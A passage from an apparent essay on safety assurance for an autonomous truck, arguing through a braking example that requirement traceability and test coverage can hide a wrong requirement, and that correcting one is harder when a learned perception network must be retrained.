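People can produce the same false reassurance. Suppose the truck's software is required to brake fully when a person is in its path within 10 metres, and it passes every test of that requirement. A child then runs out from behind a parked lorry, 3 metres in front of the truck. At 20 km/h the truck needs 6.6 metres to stop, so it hits the child even though it brakes as required and every link from the hazard to the test is in place.

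McDermid and colleagues note that safety engineers traditionally assumed a system was safe if it worked as intended. More traceability links would not correct that assumption, and neither would automatic checks on the requirements. VNVSPEC can find a missing unit or a vague word, but it checks the phrasing of a requirement, not its meaning. A board that sees 100 per cent coverage may even be less likely to ask whether the requirements are right. Inspectors in the experiment by Briand and colleagues became more certain as they became more accurate, which is desirable, but they were comparing a design with its requirements, not questioning the requirements.

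Links can still make a wrong requirement easier to find and correct, provided somebody has recorded the reason for it. NASA advises projects to record the source of every requirement. An engineer who traces the 10-metre figure back to the braking calculation can see that the calculation assumes a person already in the truck's path. The missing requirement is then fairly clear: wherever something beside the road could hide a person, the truck should slow to about 11 km/h so that it can stop within 3 metres.

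This is a good reason to keep the links, but they help only if somebody asks the question before the accident. Correcting the requirement also takes more work with a learned component. In written software, the new speed limit might need a few lines of code and a few tests. If the truck relies on its network to recognise parked lorries, hedges and doorways that could hide a child, the developers need to gather new pictures, retrain the network, and also repeat the old tests for people on the road.
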